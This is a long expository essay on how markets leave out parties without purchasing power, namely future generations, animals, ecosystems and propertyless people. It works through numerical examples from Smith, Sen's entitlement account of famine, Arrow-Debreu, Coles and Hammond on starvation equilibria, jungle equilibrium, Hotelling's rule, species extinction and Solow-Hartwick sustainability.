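# Parties without a voice in markets, from future generations and animals to people without property

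## What a market counts, and who is missing from it

A market economy allocates goods through prices, and prices depend on what buyers offer and what sellers accept. Some parties whose lives the economy shapes can neither buy nor sell. They include people not yet born, animals and ecosystems, and some living people who have no property and no work that anyone will buy. In most places, someone else owns the animals and ecosystems or the land they stand on. Scholars mostly study these parties separately, under headings such as intergenerational justice, animal welfare and poverty, but for all of them, a change in their needs does not by itself move any price. Caplin and Leahy (2023) explain in *Missing Participants, Missing Markets, and the Social Discount Rate* that market prices can only reflect the preferences of people who take part in the market. The question has lately widened to humans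 in general. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) warns that AI labour could leave workers with less leverage and consumers with fewer resources.

### How a want becomes a bid

Suppose a baker brings ten loaves to a village where twelve people are hungry. Flour, wages, rent and an ordinary profit come to $2 a loaf. Eight villagers have $5 each, two have $2.50 each, and two have nothing. Everyone would spend all they have on a loaf if they had to. At $2, ten villagers buy a loaf each and the two with no money go hungry. If those two had never lived in the village, or had gone without food for a week instead of a day, the price would still be $2 and the baker would still bake ten loaves tomorrow.

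If the two of them are now given $4 each, twelve people can pay $2, and the price rises until two drop out, just above $2.50. The villagers with $2.50 go hungry that day. But the baker is now earning at least 50 cents a loaf more than she needs to make the work worthwhile, so she bakes twelve, and the price falls back towards $2. The two were hungry from the start, but she baked two more loaves only because they now had $8 to spend.

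Adam Smith distinguished "effectual" from "absolute" demand in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), in the chapter *Of the Natural and Market Price of Commodities* (available online at Econlib). Effectual demand comes from people willing to pay the full cost of bringing a good to market. Absolute demand includes everyone who would like the good, even a very poor man who would like a coach and six horses, though no one will ever bring a coach to market for him. Smith argued that effectual demand influences the quantity produced as well as the price, because producers withdraw land, labour or capital when supply exceeds it and add more when supply falls short. He also noticed that the price rise in a shortage depends on the bidders' wealth as well as their need. Among bidders of equal wealth, it depends on need, which is how he explained the price of food in a besieged town. When bidders differ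 in wealth, a high bid may come from urgent need or from greater wealth, and nobody can tell which from the price alone.

Purchasing power, the money a party can spend, therefore limits how far its wants affect prices. Most people get it from an endowment, meaning whatever a person can bring to a market, such as labour, goods, land, shares or other rights. In *Food entitlement and agricultural production*, a lecture at the University of Florence, Sen explained that what a person can eat depends on the labour power and assets she has, what the market offers for them, and the price of food. A farm labourer can keep her strength and skill and still starve because nobody is hiring, or because food prices have risen faster than her wage. Among Sen's historical cases, the Bengal famine of 1943 and the Ethiopian famine of 1973 came without any substantial fall in food output, and the Bangladesh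 famine of 1974 came in a year of peak food availability. Sen accepted that harvests matter, since a crop failure raises the price of food and so reduces what a wage can buy. But he criticised governments for watching food per head, finding it adequate, and doing nothing.

Economists usually measure the strength of a want by willingness to pay, the most a person would give up in money to get something. The name is a little misleading. Wolf (1996), in *Markets, Justice, and the Interests of Future Generations*, observed that a destitute population is "unwilling" to pay much for bread, and that it would be absurd to conclude that they do not need it. The philosopher Peter Railton (1990), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis As A Source Of Information About Welfare*, imagined an affluent man, Smith, whose benefit puts a risk on a poorer man, Jones. Suppose Smith would pay $100 for the benefit and Jones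 would accept $60 to bear the risk. The gain exceeds the loss in dollars, but each dollar matters more to Jones, so he may lose more welfare than Smith gains unless Smith actually pays him the $60.

### Efficient outcomes with people left out

Economists judge market outcomes by a test that doesn't require comparing one person's welfare with another's. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no change could make anybody better off without making somebody worse off. The village's outcome on the first day is Pareto efficient even though two people are hungry, because giving them a loaf would mean taking it from a buyer or reducing the baker's earnings. It would not be efficient if loaves were going stale on the shelf. A well-known theorem holds that perfectly competitive markets reach Pareto efficient outcomes, but which of the many efficient outcomes they reach depends on what each person owned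 at the start.

Wolf extended the problem over time with a two-person economy. Adam and Eve own fields and forests and trade food for firewood. They can work the land sustainably, or they can work it harder and have ninety years of plenty, after which it yields almost nothing. Their trade can be Pareto efficient in each of those ninety years, since neither could gain except at the other's expense, even though the result is poverty for their descendants. Counting the descendants does not make a switch to careful farming a Pareto improvement, because Adam and Eve would lose by it and the descendants have no way to compensate them. Pareto efficiency is therefore a weak standard for judging how markets treat absent parties, because no change counts as an improvement if it leaves the present parties worse off.

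### Marking down the future

Comparisons over long periods also turn on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which people mark down a future gain or loss to compare it with a present one. At 3% a year, $100 due next year is worth $100 ÷ 1.03, or about $97, today. For $100 due in 100 years the same division applies a hundred times over:

$100 ÷ 1.03¹⁰⁰ ≈ $100 ÷ 19.2 ≈ $5.20

Anyone who can invest at 3% needs only about $5 now to have $100 in a century, so $100 due then is worth about $5 today. At 1% it is worth about $37, and at 5% about 76 cents.

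Market interest rates come out of bargains between living lenders and borrowers. Caplin and Leahy identify two groups missing from those bargains. People who would like to borrow but cannot tend to care more about the present than the market rate implies, so counting them would raise the average discount rate. Future generations would care more about the future, so counting them would lower it. A correction made for future generations therefore may not serve the poor. Caplin and Leahy do not conclude that governments should abandon market rates. If a government can move money freely between rich and poor and between old and young, it can generally help either group at lower cost that way than through projects that earn less than the market return. That is a large assumption, and they acknowledge that they set political feasibility aside.

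### Five ways to count

A party can influence what a market produces by selling something, owning something, being able to defend what it owns, or having someone else pay on its behalf. It can also have influence from outside the market, through the decisions of officials.

The thing most people sell is their work. *The Turing Trap* (2022), an essay on AI that imitates human abilities, argues that people who control an indispensable asset, such as useful knowledge, gain a say in decisions as well as a higher income. People keep the power that comes with this knowledge as long as it exists only in human heads.

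Owning something can bring income without work. In the same Econlib chapter, Smith described French vineyards on soil so rare that all the suitable land in the country could not meet the demand for the wine. Labourers and merchants in that trade earned roughly what they would have earned elsewhere. The extra went to the landowner, and Smith thought this could continue for centuries. Economists call such income rent, meaning what an owner receives for something scarce beyond what it takes to bring it into use. In this sense, the owner of a patent or a mine can collect rent as well as a landlord.

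An owner who cannot enforce their property rights may soon lose the property. The legal scholar Richard Posner argued that a system of rights protects potential victims, because anyone who wants to harm them must pay whatever they demand. In *The Economics of Justice and the Criterion of Wealth Maximization*, a review of Posner's book, Hammond (1982) replied that this protects people who "happen to be able to exercise rights". Young children and animals cannot go to court or refuse an offer.

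Parties with neither money nor rights depend on a proxy, someone who has one or the other and acts in the market for them. Posner accepted that people who cannot earn a living therefore get no say in how resources are used unless someone with wealth happens to care about them. Hammond found this ethically unacceptable and said that most people he knew would too, but Posner's account is hard to fault as a description of how purchasing power works. Proxies bid for what they themselves want, which may differ from what the other party needs. A parent can be callous, and Wolf pointed out that even a loving one may choose to deplete a resource if the benefits last through the grandchildren's lives and the damage comes later. A milder version of this gap appears when software shops for a person, because nobody can specify a person's preferences perfectly. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) discusses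 this difficulty.

When officials appraise a project or rule, such as a dam or a pollution limit, they can count a party's welfare whether or not it has money. Economists say that a party has standing if its gains and losses are counted in such an appraisal. Railton hoped that analysts would give standing to people not yet alive. He thought that judging a long-lived policy by the present generation's time preferences was worse than judging a national air standard by asking only people in Kansas. But officials answer to voters, and future people are missing from elections as well as markets, the difficulty named in the title of Doeleman and Sandler's *The Intergenerational Case of Missing Markets and Missing Voters* (1998).

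### The four groups compared

| Party | Sells something | Owns something | Can defend what it owns | A proxy pays | Officials count its welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future people | Not yet | Not yet, though they may inherit | No | Parents; owners who save resources to sell later | Sometimes, often at a discount |
| Animals | No; owners sell them and their products | No; people own them | No | Owners, where care pays; charities and concerned buyers | Partly, often through human concern for them |
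| Ecosystems | No; landholders sell what they yield | Rarely, where law makes a river a person | Only through human guardians | Conservation buyers; governments | Mostly as benefits to people |
| People with no property | Labour, if anyone will buy it | Little or nothing | In law yes, but they have little to defend | Family, charity, the state | Usually, though money measures understate their needs |

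Unlike the other missing parties, future people are only temporarily absent. They will one day have money and wants, so a present owner who expects to sell to them has some reason to hold resources back. That reason weakens the further in the future they live. In the simple game that Doeleman and Sandler analysed, generations can insure one another against a shared risk if they overlap and are close enough in time. Where they are not, Doeleman and Sandler call for minimum environmental standards with constitutional force.

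Markets already include animals, as goods. In October 2025 the Michigan Court of Appeals rejected a petition for habeas corpus, the legal challenge to unlawful detention, on behalf of chimpanzees in a zoo. The court reasoned that the common law treats animals, including wild ones, as property, according to a summary by the State Bar of Michigan. Colorado's Supreme Court had ruled the same way on five zoo elephants that January, and it remarked that courts had denied every such petition from the group behind the case, according to Duane Morris' *Colorado Supreme Court Concludes (Unsurprisingly) That Elephants Aren’t Persons*. By contrast, the common law did recognise artificial entities such as corporations as persons, as Duane Morris' *Nonhuman Rights Project Loses Another “Personhood” Case* notes. An owner's interest in an animal extends as far as the animal is profitable. Posner made this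 point about sheep, deriving their optimal number from what one more sheep yields and what it costs to keep, without considering their contentment. Strong demand for wool increases the number of sheep but doesn't necessarily improve their treatment.

Ecosystems are harder to classify. National Geographic's *Happy the elephant is not a person, New York's highest court rules* mentions that some countries have granted legal personhood to bodies of water. A river with that status is closer to being an owner than a chimpanzee is in Michigan, though a human still has to speak and sign for it. An ecosystem may also spread across many properties or lie outside all of them, so that no single owner gains by looking after the whole. People also disagree about whether a forest has a welfare separate from that of the creatures in it. According to the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, market exchange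 assumes that interested parties either act for themselves or have an agent, so it leaves out life forms without an advocate. Ecosystems share this position with future people.

People without property face no such barrier. They can sign contracts, go to court and, in many countries, vote, but they have nothing to bid with. Their exclusion is therefore the simplest to reverse, at least mechanically. With $4, each penniless villager immediately became a customer. Money can't make a salmon a customer, and money for people a century from now has to be held by trustees, who may spend it on something else. Even the person in Posner's hardest case, who could never support himself, needs only an income to become an effectual demander.

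### What different kinds of evidence can establish

The evidence on how these parties fare comes in several kinds, each suited to different questions. A theoretical model shows what follows from its assumptions. Wolf concluded that a celebrated model of mining found conditions under which idealised markets use a resource optimally over time, but left open whether real markets meet them. Price records can show whether owners hold resources back for later buyers, but not whether those buyers end up well off. Family records show what parents leave to their children, though a bequest may be only savings that the parents did not live to spend. Laboratory experiments can isolate why traders make deals that hurt an outsider, but the stakes are usually small. Production figures, surveys and votes on farm animals let researchers compare what people buy with what they say they would support. Official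 appraisals show whose welfare governments count on paper, but are weaker evidence of what governments then do. Field trials that assign conservation payments at random come closest to measuring what a payment changes, though only in one region and over a few years. Land and wage records and case histories show what happened to people who lost their land or could not enforce their rights, but many causes were at work at once. Models of automation describe an economy that nobody has yet observed, so their results are only as reliable as their assumptions about what machines will do and who will own them.

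## Theory of people with nothing to sell and owners with no power

The hungry villagers have no counterpart in the best-known mathematical model of a market economy, because the model assumes that everyone can stay alive without trading. In *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, Arrow and Debreu (1954) set out to prove that some set of prices can balance every market at once. Léon Walras had written down the equations for such an economy in the nineteenth century but never conclusively showed that they had a solution. In equilibrium, each firm maximizes its profit at the going prices, each household buys the best bundle it can afford, and no good is in short supply. Arrow and Debreu first proved that such an equilibrium exists if, among other things, every household could live on what it already has and still have some of every commodity left to sell. They called this assumption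 "clearly unrealistic", but their proof depends on it or something like it.

### Why the proof needs everyone to survive

The proof treats the economy as a kind of game. Households choose what to consume, firms choose what to produce, and an imaginary extra player sets the prices, raising the price of whatever is scarce. A theorem guarantees a point at which no player wants to change their choice, if a small change in prices changes each household's options only a little.

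Write p for the prices, ω for what a household has, and X for the set of consumption plans that would keep it alive. Leaving aside income from firms' profits, the household can choose any plan x in X that satisfies

p·x ≤ p·ω

A household's options change smoothly as long as its income, p·ω, is greater than the cost of the cheapest plan in its consumption set X. A household that could live on its own stock and still have some of everything to sell always meets this condition, because at least one price is above zero. But if a household's income only just covers the cheapest plan, the slightest fall in income removes all of its options at once.

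An example shows the damage this can do. One landowner has a farm, and ten workers have nothing but their labour. Each person needs 1 unit of food a week to live. The first worker adds 2.4 units to the farm's weekly output, the second adds 2.2, and each further worker adds 0.2 less than the one before, so the tenth adds 0.6. The landowner takes the going wage as given, as she would if many others were hiring, and hires another worker whenever that worker would add at least as much food as the wage.

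A worker needs a wage of at least 1 to survive. At that wage, ten people want jobs but the employer wants only eight workers, and at higher wages she wants fewer. She would hire more below 1, and all ten at 0.6 or less, but nobody can live on those wages. No wage makes the number of workers on offer equal the number she wants, so the economy has no equilibrium in Arrow and Debreu's sense.

Arrow and Debreu knew about this problem. Their second theorem replaces the assumption with a milder one. A household must still be able to live on what it has, but it needs only one thing to sell, a kind of labour that always produces more of something everybody wants when more of it is used, without extra land or materials. They thought domestic service might qualify. They also described how equilibrium could fail if production needs labour and land in fixed proportions, since beyond some point more labour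 adds no output.

### An equilibrium in which people starve

Coles and Hammond (1993), in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, named the survival assumption, which holds that everyone can survive without trade, and then dropped it. They pointed out that very few peasant societies are truly self-sufficient, and that even in those, few individuals could last long alone. The assumption also rules out starvation in the model, because people who can survive without trade, and don't have to accept a trade that makes them worse off, will survive with trade too. Starvation in the real world must then result from something the model leaves out, such as a monopoly or a badly designed tax, and the natural cure would be freer markets. Coles and Hammond wanted to know whether people could starve in a market without these flaws.

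Coles and Hammond treated survival as an additional good that a person either has or lacks. Anyone who eats at least the subsistence amount lives and can work, and anyone who eats less dies. The price of survival itself is always zero because nobody can buy or sell the right to live, though some people can't afford the food they need to live. They also allowed people exactly on the margin of survival to either live or die. With that change, the farm has an equilibrium in which the wage is 1, eight workers live on it, and two starve. The two who starve may be just as strong and willing to work as the others, but they can't get a job by offering to work for 0.8 because they couldn't live on that wage.

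| Workers who eat | Food the last one adds | Total food | Left for the landowner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.2 | 12.6 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 13.6 | 5.6 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 14.4 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 15.0 | 5.0 |

Feeding the last two workers would take 2 units of food, and they would add only 1.4. The landowner would have to give up the other 0.6, leaving her with 5 units instead of 5.6. She would still have five times what she needs to live, but she would be worse off, so saving the two workers is not a Pareto improvement. The eighth worker, by contrast, adds exactly as much as he eats, so letting him starve would be inefficient. Under Pareto efficiency, letting a worker starve is inefficient only if he could be kept alive without making anyone else worse off.

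Coles and Hammond proved that, in large economies, the theorem that competitive markets are efficient still holds when some people starve. They were partly correcting a belief among economists that starvation must mean prices have stopped working properly. They also showed that the starving cannot "block" the outcome, the economic term for leaving with what they own and doing better among themselves. The two workers on the farm, for example, could leave but would have no land to work.

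Feeding all ten workers is efficient too. The Pareto test doesn't rank the two outcomes, so anyone who prefers the one without deaths needs a further principle about distribution. Coles and Hammond drew this conclusion themselves.

The example assumes that the landowner cares only about her own food. If she would gladly give up 0.6 units to save two lives, then feeding them makes everyone better off. Some people told Coles and Hammond that private charity would therefore solve the problem. They replied that when there are many possible donors, each has a reason to wait for the others to pay, and the kindest people end up paying.

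### Which remedies work

A transfer is enough to save everyone on the farm. If a government takes 4 units from the landowner and gives 0.4 to each of the ten workers, they can all live on a wage of 0.6, so they all work and produce 15 units. The landowner pays 6 in wages and 4 in tax, and keeps 5. Coles and Hammond proved that, under fairly mild conditions, suitable transfers can make any efficient outcome, including one in which everybody lives, a market equilibrium.

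Their own example has many small farmers, and each unit of food takes a fixed amount of land and labour. To illustrate with numbers, suppose 100 farmers have 150 plots between them, and a unit of food takes one plot and half of one person's labour. Seventy-five people can work all the land and grow 150 units, 50% more than everyone needs. If 50 farmers own three plots each and the other 50 own none, the wage settles at one unit of food and 25 of the landless starve. Each landowner, who also works, eats 2.5 units. Under other distributions of land, people with small holdings also starve, because the rent they get for their land doesn't buy enough food.

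Dividing the land equally would save everyone, because each person's plot and a half would grow 1.5 units of food and take three-quarters of one person's labour. A tax of two-thirds on all rents would also save everyone if the government divided the money equally, since each person would receive enough for 1 unit of food. Labour would be so plentiful that the wage would fall to zero, as it also does in some models of automation. The landless would live entirely on the payment, and each landowner would still eat 2 units. The government could equally well use the tax to buy food and hand it out.

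A food subsidy, by contrast, saves nobody in this economy. If the government cuts the shop price of food and funds the cut with taxes on rents or wages, the price growers receive rises by the full amount of the subsidy. Wages and rents rise with it, and the taxes take the increase away. Prices relative to after-tax incomes stay the same, and the same people starve. Coles and Hammond warned that this result depends on farmers using land and labour in fixed proportions. Where farmers can substitute one for the other, the taxes might change how many people they hire.

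The model also treats starvation as happening in a single moment. Coles and Hammond acknowledged that malnutrition kills gradually, often through disease, and that in a famine prices rise quickly and whole villages leave in search of food. They believed a more realistic model would lead to much the same conclusions, but they did not build one. Their result shows that starvation can happen without any market failure, though it takes historical evidence to establish whether a particular famine happened that way.

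### Bengal in 1943

The most famous historical case comes from Amartya Sen's *Poverty and Famines* (1981). The book's central term, entitlement, means all the bundles of goods a person could legally get by using what she has, including any state benefits she can claim.

Sen argued that most victims of the Bengal famine, which killed between two and three million people by most estimates, starved because what they had could buy less food than before. By his calculation, Bengal's food supply in 1943 was about 5% below the average of the previous five years, but 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Yet the wholesale price of rice in Calcutta nearly tripled between December 1942 and August 1943. The war had brought heavy military spending to the city, Japan's conquest of Burma had cut off a source of imported rice, and a cyclone had damaged the winter crop. Traders and households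 who expected prices to keep rising held on to their stocks.

Farm labourers depended on money wages, which did not keep up with food prices. By Sen's figures, farm wages in 1943 were about a quarter higher than at the start of the war, while food grain cost nearly four times as much, so a day's work bought roughly a third as much grain as before. People who sold fish, crafts or haircuts paid more for rice and also lost income, because their customers were spending more on rice and had less left for anything else. The authorities had also confiscated many fishermen's boats so that a Japanese invasion force could not use them. Sharecroppers were often no richer than labourers in ordinary years, but they were paid in a share of the crop, and fewer of them became destitute. Many industrial workers in Calcutta could buy rice at subsidised prices.

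As on the imaginary farm, the people who died in Bengal were mostly those with only labour or services to sell. The cause was somewhat different, because the farm has too many workers for its land, while in Bengal other buyers had more money to spend and bid the price of rice above what these people could afford. That is closer to what happened in the baker's village when the two penniless villagers got $4 each and outbid the two with $2.50.

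The economist Peter Bowbrick attacked this account in *Food Policy* in 1986. He argued that the crop statistics were too unreliable to support Sen's comparison, that the food shortage was severe, and that Sen's theory would lead governments to choose the wrong remedies. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda later concluded that the harvest had fallen short, that there was little evidence of hoarding on the scale officials alleged, and that the British government's wartime priorities had kept out the imports Bengal needed.

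Sen replied to Bowbrick that the entitlement approach had never required food supply to hold steady, and he defended his reading of the figures. His general point holds even if Bowbrick and Ó Gráda are right about the harvest, since a shortage alone can't explain why farm labourers died in greater proportion than sharecroppers in the same districts. But the size of the shortage matters a great deal for relief. If there is enough grain, giving money to the hungry lets them buy it. If there isn't, their extra money pushes the price up further and somebody else goes hungry, unless more grain arrives, and Bengal needed ships to bring it. On relief, the critics have the stronger argument, at least for 1943.

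Sen's definition of entitlement excludes food that a starving person could get by looting, because looting is illegal. He observed that people had died near well-stocked food shops that the state protected, and he wrote that starvation deaths can reflect "legality with a vengeance". The shopkeepers' rice was safe because the state was prepared to use force against anyone who took it.

### When strength decides who holds what

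Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, removed that protection. They took the standard model of people exchanging a fixed stock of goods and replaced each person's endowment with a place in a ranking of strength, which everybody knows. A stronger person can take anything from a weaker one, who gives it up without a fight. A jungle equilibrium is a distribution of goods in which nobody wants anything that they are strong enough to take.

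*No Prices No Games!* (Richter and Rubinstein 2024) presents the simplest version, in which people compete for houses and each can occupy only one. Suppose Ana is stronger than Ben, and Ben is stronger than Carla. Ana and Ben both like the river house best, and Ben's second choice is the hill house. Carla wants the hill house too, and nobody wants the house by the road. Ana takes the river house, Ben takes the hill house, and Carla gets the house by the road. Ben would prefer Ana's house, and Carla would prefer Ben's, but neither is strong enough to evict the occupant. In general, the strongest person chooses first, the next strongest chooses from what remains, and so on.

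This outcome is Pareto efficient because any other arrangement would make at least one person worse off, namely the strongest person whose house would change. Everyone stronger would keep the same house, so this person would have to move to one that was available when they chose, and they had already chosen their favourite from those houses. Piccione and Rubinstein proved a similar result for goods that people can divide, such as grain, under some technical conditions. They also assumed a limit to how much each person can consume, because otherwise the strongest would take everything.

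Wealth and strength sometimes produce the same result. Piccione and Rubinstein imagined a chief who owns all the houses and wants only gold, and a group of merchants who have gold and want only houses. In a competitive market, the richest merchant gets his favourite house, the second richest gets his favourite among the rest, and the poorest gets whatever is left. If the merchants instead took the houses by force, and their ranking by strength matched their ranking by wealth, each would end up with the same house, but the chief would get no gold.

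The efficiency result has limits. If Ana likes two houses equally, she may occupy the one Ben prefers, and nothing in the jungle makes her move. Richter and Rubinstein showed that the result can also fail when people care who their neighbours are, and that some of these cases have no equilibrium. Production creates further problems. In his own closing remarks to the 2007 article, Piccione pointed out that it isn't clear how firms would operate in the jungle, where nobody has defined ownership. A strong person could also use up inputs that weaker people need, even when other inputs would serve him just as well.

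Many readers will object that markets encourage people to produce things, while force only moves things around and wastes effort on fighting. In separate remarks, Rubinstein answered that the jungle encourages people to build up strength, which a society may need against invaders, and that nobody has to fight when everyone knows who would win. The second answer works within the model but depends heavily on a known ranking, since people who disagree about who is stronger may well fight to find out. The first seems weaker because the basic model starts with a fixed stock of goods, so we can't use it to work out whether anyone would plant a field that a stronger neighbour could harvest. Rubinstein wanted to show how easily an economist could praise the jungle with the theorems that textbooks use to praise markets, but he wasn't recommending it. He thought that a judgement of either system should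 depend on how people first got their wealth or strength.

In the jungle, as Richter and Rubinstein put it, people hold things rather than own them. The standard exchange model instead treats people as owners, with the usually unstated assumption that someone enforces their rights perfectly and at no cost. A landowner in the model therefore keeps her farm even if someone stronger wants it. In practice, a landowner who could never defend her farm herself depends on whoever enforces her rights, usually a state with courts and police. States have sometimes failed to protect owners, and have sometimes taken their property themselves.

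The Pareto test does not help a weak owner when that promise fails. Suppose a worker stronger than the landowner drives her out, takes over the farm and hires on the same terms. The new owner eats 5.6 units, and the old one competes with nine workers for eight jobs. Two people still starve, and the outcome is still Pareto efficient. Giving the farm back would not be a Pareto improvement, because the thief would be worse off.

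## Theory of owners and parents acting for the unborn

People not yet born would be weaker than anyone else in the jungle that Piccione and Rubinstein imagined. There, as in a market, they depend on what earlier people leave them. Economists have theories about why an owner who hopes to sell to later buyers, or a parent who cares about her children, might leave something for the unborn without being told to.

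### Waiting for a better price

The American economist Harold Hotelling set out the theory of the owner in *The Economics of Exhaustible Resources* (1931). The online note *Hotelling's Theorem* explains that he treated a deposit of oil or ore as an asset, much like money in the bank. Suppose oil sells for $40 a barrel and costs $10 to pump, so an owner clears $30. If she pumps a barrel now and banks the $30 at 10%, she will have $33 next year. She will leave the barrel in the ground only if she expects to clear at least $33 by waiting, which requires a price of at least $43 if pumping still costs $10.

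Other owners make the same comparison. If they expect to clear less than $33 next year, they pump more now, which lowers today's price and leaves less oil for next year, so next year's price rises. If they expect more than $33, they hold oil back and the prices move the other way. The adjustment stops when selling and waiting pay equally well. With p₁ and p₂ for the prices in the two years, c for the cost of extraction and r for the interest rate, that happens when

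p₂ − c = (1 + r) × (p₁ − c)

Under Hotelling's rule, owners leave some of a resource in the ground only if they expect its price, net of extraction cost, to rise at the rate of interest.

Suppose that many competing owners hold 100 units of a resource between them, extraction costs nothing, and there are only two periods. In each period, buyers will take q units if the price is 100 − q dollars. Since the owners sell everything in the end, the later buyers get 100 − q₁ units and pay a price of q₁. At 10% interest, the rule requires

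q₁ = 1.1 × (100 − q₁)

so the owners sell 52.4 units in the first period and 47.6 in the second. The price rises from $47.60 to $52.40. At 50% interest, they sell 60 units first and 40 later, and the price rises from $40 to $60.

No owner has to live through both periods. An owner who expects to die soon can sell the deposit to someone younger, who will pay for it today because she expects to sell the contents later. Successive owners who are entirely selfish could therefore save a resource for buyers centuries later. But each owner has to believe that she won't lose the deposit before she can sell it. If the owners see a 27% chance of losing it between the two periods, waiting is worthwhile only if the price rises by about 50%, even though the bank pays only 10%. They then sell 60 units immediately, just as they would at 50% interest.

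The rule protects the owners' wealth. At 10% interest the whole deposit is worth about $4,760 at the start, and any unit the owners keep gains value as fast as money in the bank. The rule does not protect later buyers, who in the example want the resource as much as the earlier buyers did but get less of it and pay more. They do even worse if they are poorer than the earlier buyers. If they can pay only $50 less per unit at any given quantity, the owners sell 76.2 units in the first period and keep only 23.8, however badly the later buyers need the resource, because owners save according to what later buyers can pay.

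*Hotelling's Theorem* also points out that the rule is the condition for using oil efficiently over time. But Hotelling's own standard for the best use of a resource already favours the present. *Time discounting in Harold Hotelling's approach to natural resource economics* (Franco, Gaspard and Mueller, 2019) notes that he applied a positive discount rate to the "social value" of a resource as well as to the owner's profit. With no discounting, the best division of the 100 units between equally eager present and future buyers would be 50 each. At any interest rate above zero, the market leaves future buyers with less than that. Price records can test the separate question of whether real prices have followed Hotelling's path.

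### Efficient for whom

Howarth and Norgaard (1990), in *Intergenerational Resource Rights, Efficiency, and Social Optimality*, asked what happens to such an economy when a different generation owns the resource. In their model of overlapping generations, old and young people trade with each other before the old die. Each division of rights between the generations leads to a different efficient outcome, with its own prices and interest rate.

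Suppose the old will live for one more 35-year period and the young for two. There are 100 units of fuel, which can be stored, and a harvest of 100 units of food in each period, which can't. The old and the young each own half of the first harvest, and the young own all of the second. Everyone spends equal amounts on food and fuel, and the young care as much about their later life as about the present. The only thing left to decide is who owns the fuel.

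| | The old own the fuel | The young own the fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate, measured in food | 5.3% a year | 0.8% a year |
| Fuel burned in the first period | 86 | 57 |
| Fuel left for the second period | 14 | 43 |

If the young own the fuel, they are richer and have a long life to provide for, so they keep more of the fuel and accept a lower return on their savings. Hotelling's rule holds and the outcome is Pareto efficient in both columns.

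Norgaard later described the finding as "conceptually elementary" but at odds with how resource economists usually thought. They tended to ask whether markets use resources efficiently, and he thought they also needed to ask who should own the resources, a view he developed in *Sustainability as Intergenerational Equity* (1991). The result also complicates using a market interest rate to decide how much to leave to the future, because the rate depends on how much the living have already kept. In *Intergenerational Transfers and the Social Discount Rate*, Howarth and Norgaard concluded that even in ideal markets the right discount rate depends on bequests people decide on outside the market. The young in the example are at least alive to own fuel, but people not yet born would need a trustee to hold it for them.

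### When killing the herd pays

Conservationists usually blamed the overhunting of whales on open access, where each hunter knows that any whale he spares will go to somebody else. Clark (1973), in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, showed that a single owner with no rivals might kill every animal too. She might do so even though whales, unlike oil, can breed, so an owner who leaves them in the sea gains from the growth of the herd as well as from any rise in price.

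Suppose someone owns a herd of 1,000 whales that can grow by at most 4% a year, and she clears $10,000 on each whale she kills. If she takes only the yearly growth, she earns $400,000 a year. If she kills the whole herd and puts the $10 million in a bank at 6%, she earns $600,000 a year. At 3% the bank would pay her only $300,000, so she would keep the herd.

Extermination is profitable only if the interest rate is higher than the species' fastest possible growth rate and the last animals sell for more than it costs to find and kill them. Whales often become harder to find as they grow scarce, which can save the survivors. The simple calculation also assumes that the owner can sell a thousand whales at once without lowering the price, and that she doesn't expect whales to become much more valuable. If she expected the profit on each whale to rise by 3% a year, the herd's value would grow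 by about 7% a year, and she would do better to wait.

Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, dropped the assumption that each extra animal is worth as much as the one before. In her model of a fishery, whether the owner fishes the stock to extinction depends on its starting size as well as the interest rate. An owner who starts with plenty of fish may keep them even when the interest rate exceeds the growth rate, while one who starts with few may fish them out.

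Some species also have a minimum viable population, below which deaths outnumber births. Cropper proved that if a fish stock starts only slightly above this minimum, and some fishing is still profitable below it, the owner profits most by catching them all, whatever the interest rate. A stock that small recovers so slowly that its future catch is worth almost nothing today. Cropper observed that earlier open-access fishing might have left the stock this small. This matters for proposals to save a species by giving it an owner, because governments tend to consider them only after the species has become scarce.

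### Turning oil into machines

An owner can follow Hotelling's rule and still spend all the proceeds on herself. Her descendants then inherit an empty oilfield and nothing to replace it. In *Intergenerational Equity and Exhaustible Resources* (1974), Robert Solow asked how much every generation could consume, forever, if production needs a resource that is running out. In his model the answer could be more than zero, because people could gradually replace the resource with machines. A few years later John Hartwick gave a rule for doing this. Each generation should invest all the rent from the resource (here, its whole value after extraction costs) in machines and other capital that people can produce.

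To see why the rule works, write p for the net price of oil, R for the amount used each year, and r for the return on machines, which equals the interest rate. Investment is pR, and people consume the rest of output. Over a short time, output changes in two ways. The new machines add r × pR, and the fall in oil use subtracts p times the fall. Investment changes as well, because the price rises and the amount used falls. The effect of the fall in oil use is the same on output and on investment, so it cancels, and what remains is

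change in consumption = R × (rp − change in p)

Under Hotelling's rule, the price of a resource rises at the rate of interest. Consumption then stays constant if the owner also follows Hartwick's rule and invests everything she gets from selling the resource. She has a selfish reason to time her sales by Hotelling's rule, but not to invest all the proceeds.

Whether consumption can stay constant forever depends on how well machines can replace oil. In Solow's leading case, the workforce stays the same size, machines never wear out, and output is KᵃRᵇ, where K is the stock of machines and R is the rate of oil use. Consumption can then stay constant only if a is greater than b, meaning that machines contribute more to output than oil does. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, each doubling of the stock of machines lets the economy produce the same output with one eighth of the oil, and a finite oilfield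 can last forever. If the two numbers are swapped, each doubling cuts the oil needed by only about a fifth, and the field eventually runs out.

The ecological economist Herman Daly thought this way of modelling production was fundamentally wrong. He argued that machines mostly process natural materials, so they complement nature and can't replace it. More fishing boats, for example, don't help when the fish have gone. Solow's formula also lets output per barrel of oil grow without limit. If output per barrel is limited, a finite stock can produce only a finite total, and without new inventions no amount of saving can sustain consumption forever.

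Both sides have good examples. Telephone companies replaced a lot of copper with glass fibre, but nobody can build a substitute for a stable climate. Solow's mathematics assumes that substitution is possible, so it can't be used to settle the dispute. His approach seems reasonable for many minerals but much less so for living systems. Even where machines replace what a forest provides for people, they do nothing for the animals that lived in it.

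### Parents and their heirs

Some owners will want to save and invest because they care about their children and later descendants, a motive called dynastic altruism. Barro (1974), in *Are Government Bonds Net Wealth?*, argued that this motive can make people behave as though they would live forever, so long as gifts or bequests connect each generation to the next.

Groth (2016), in *Bequests and the modified golden rule*, a set of lecture notes, writes out the model. Let V₀ be the satisfaction a parent gets from her own consumption and U₁ the total wellbeing of her children, which she multiplies by a weight β between zero and one. Her total wellbeing is

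U₀ = V₀ + βU₁

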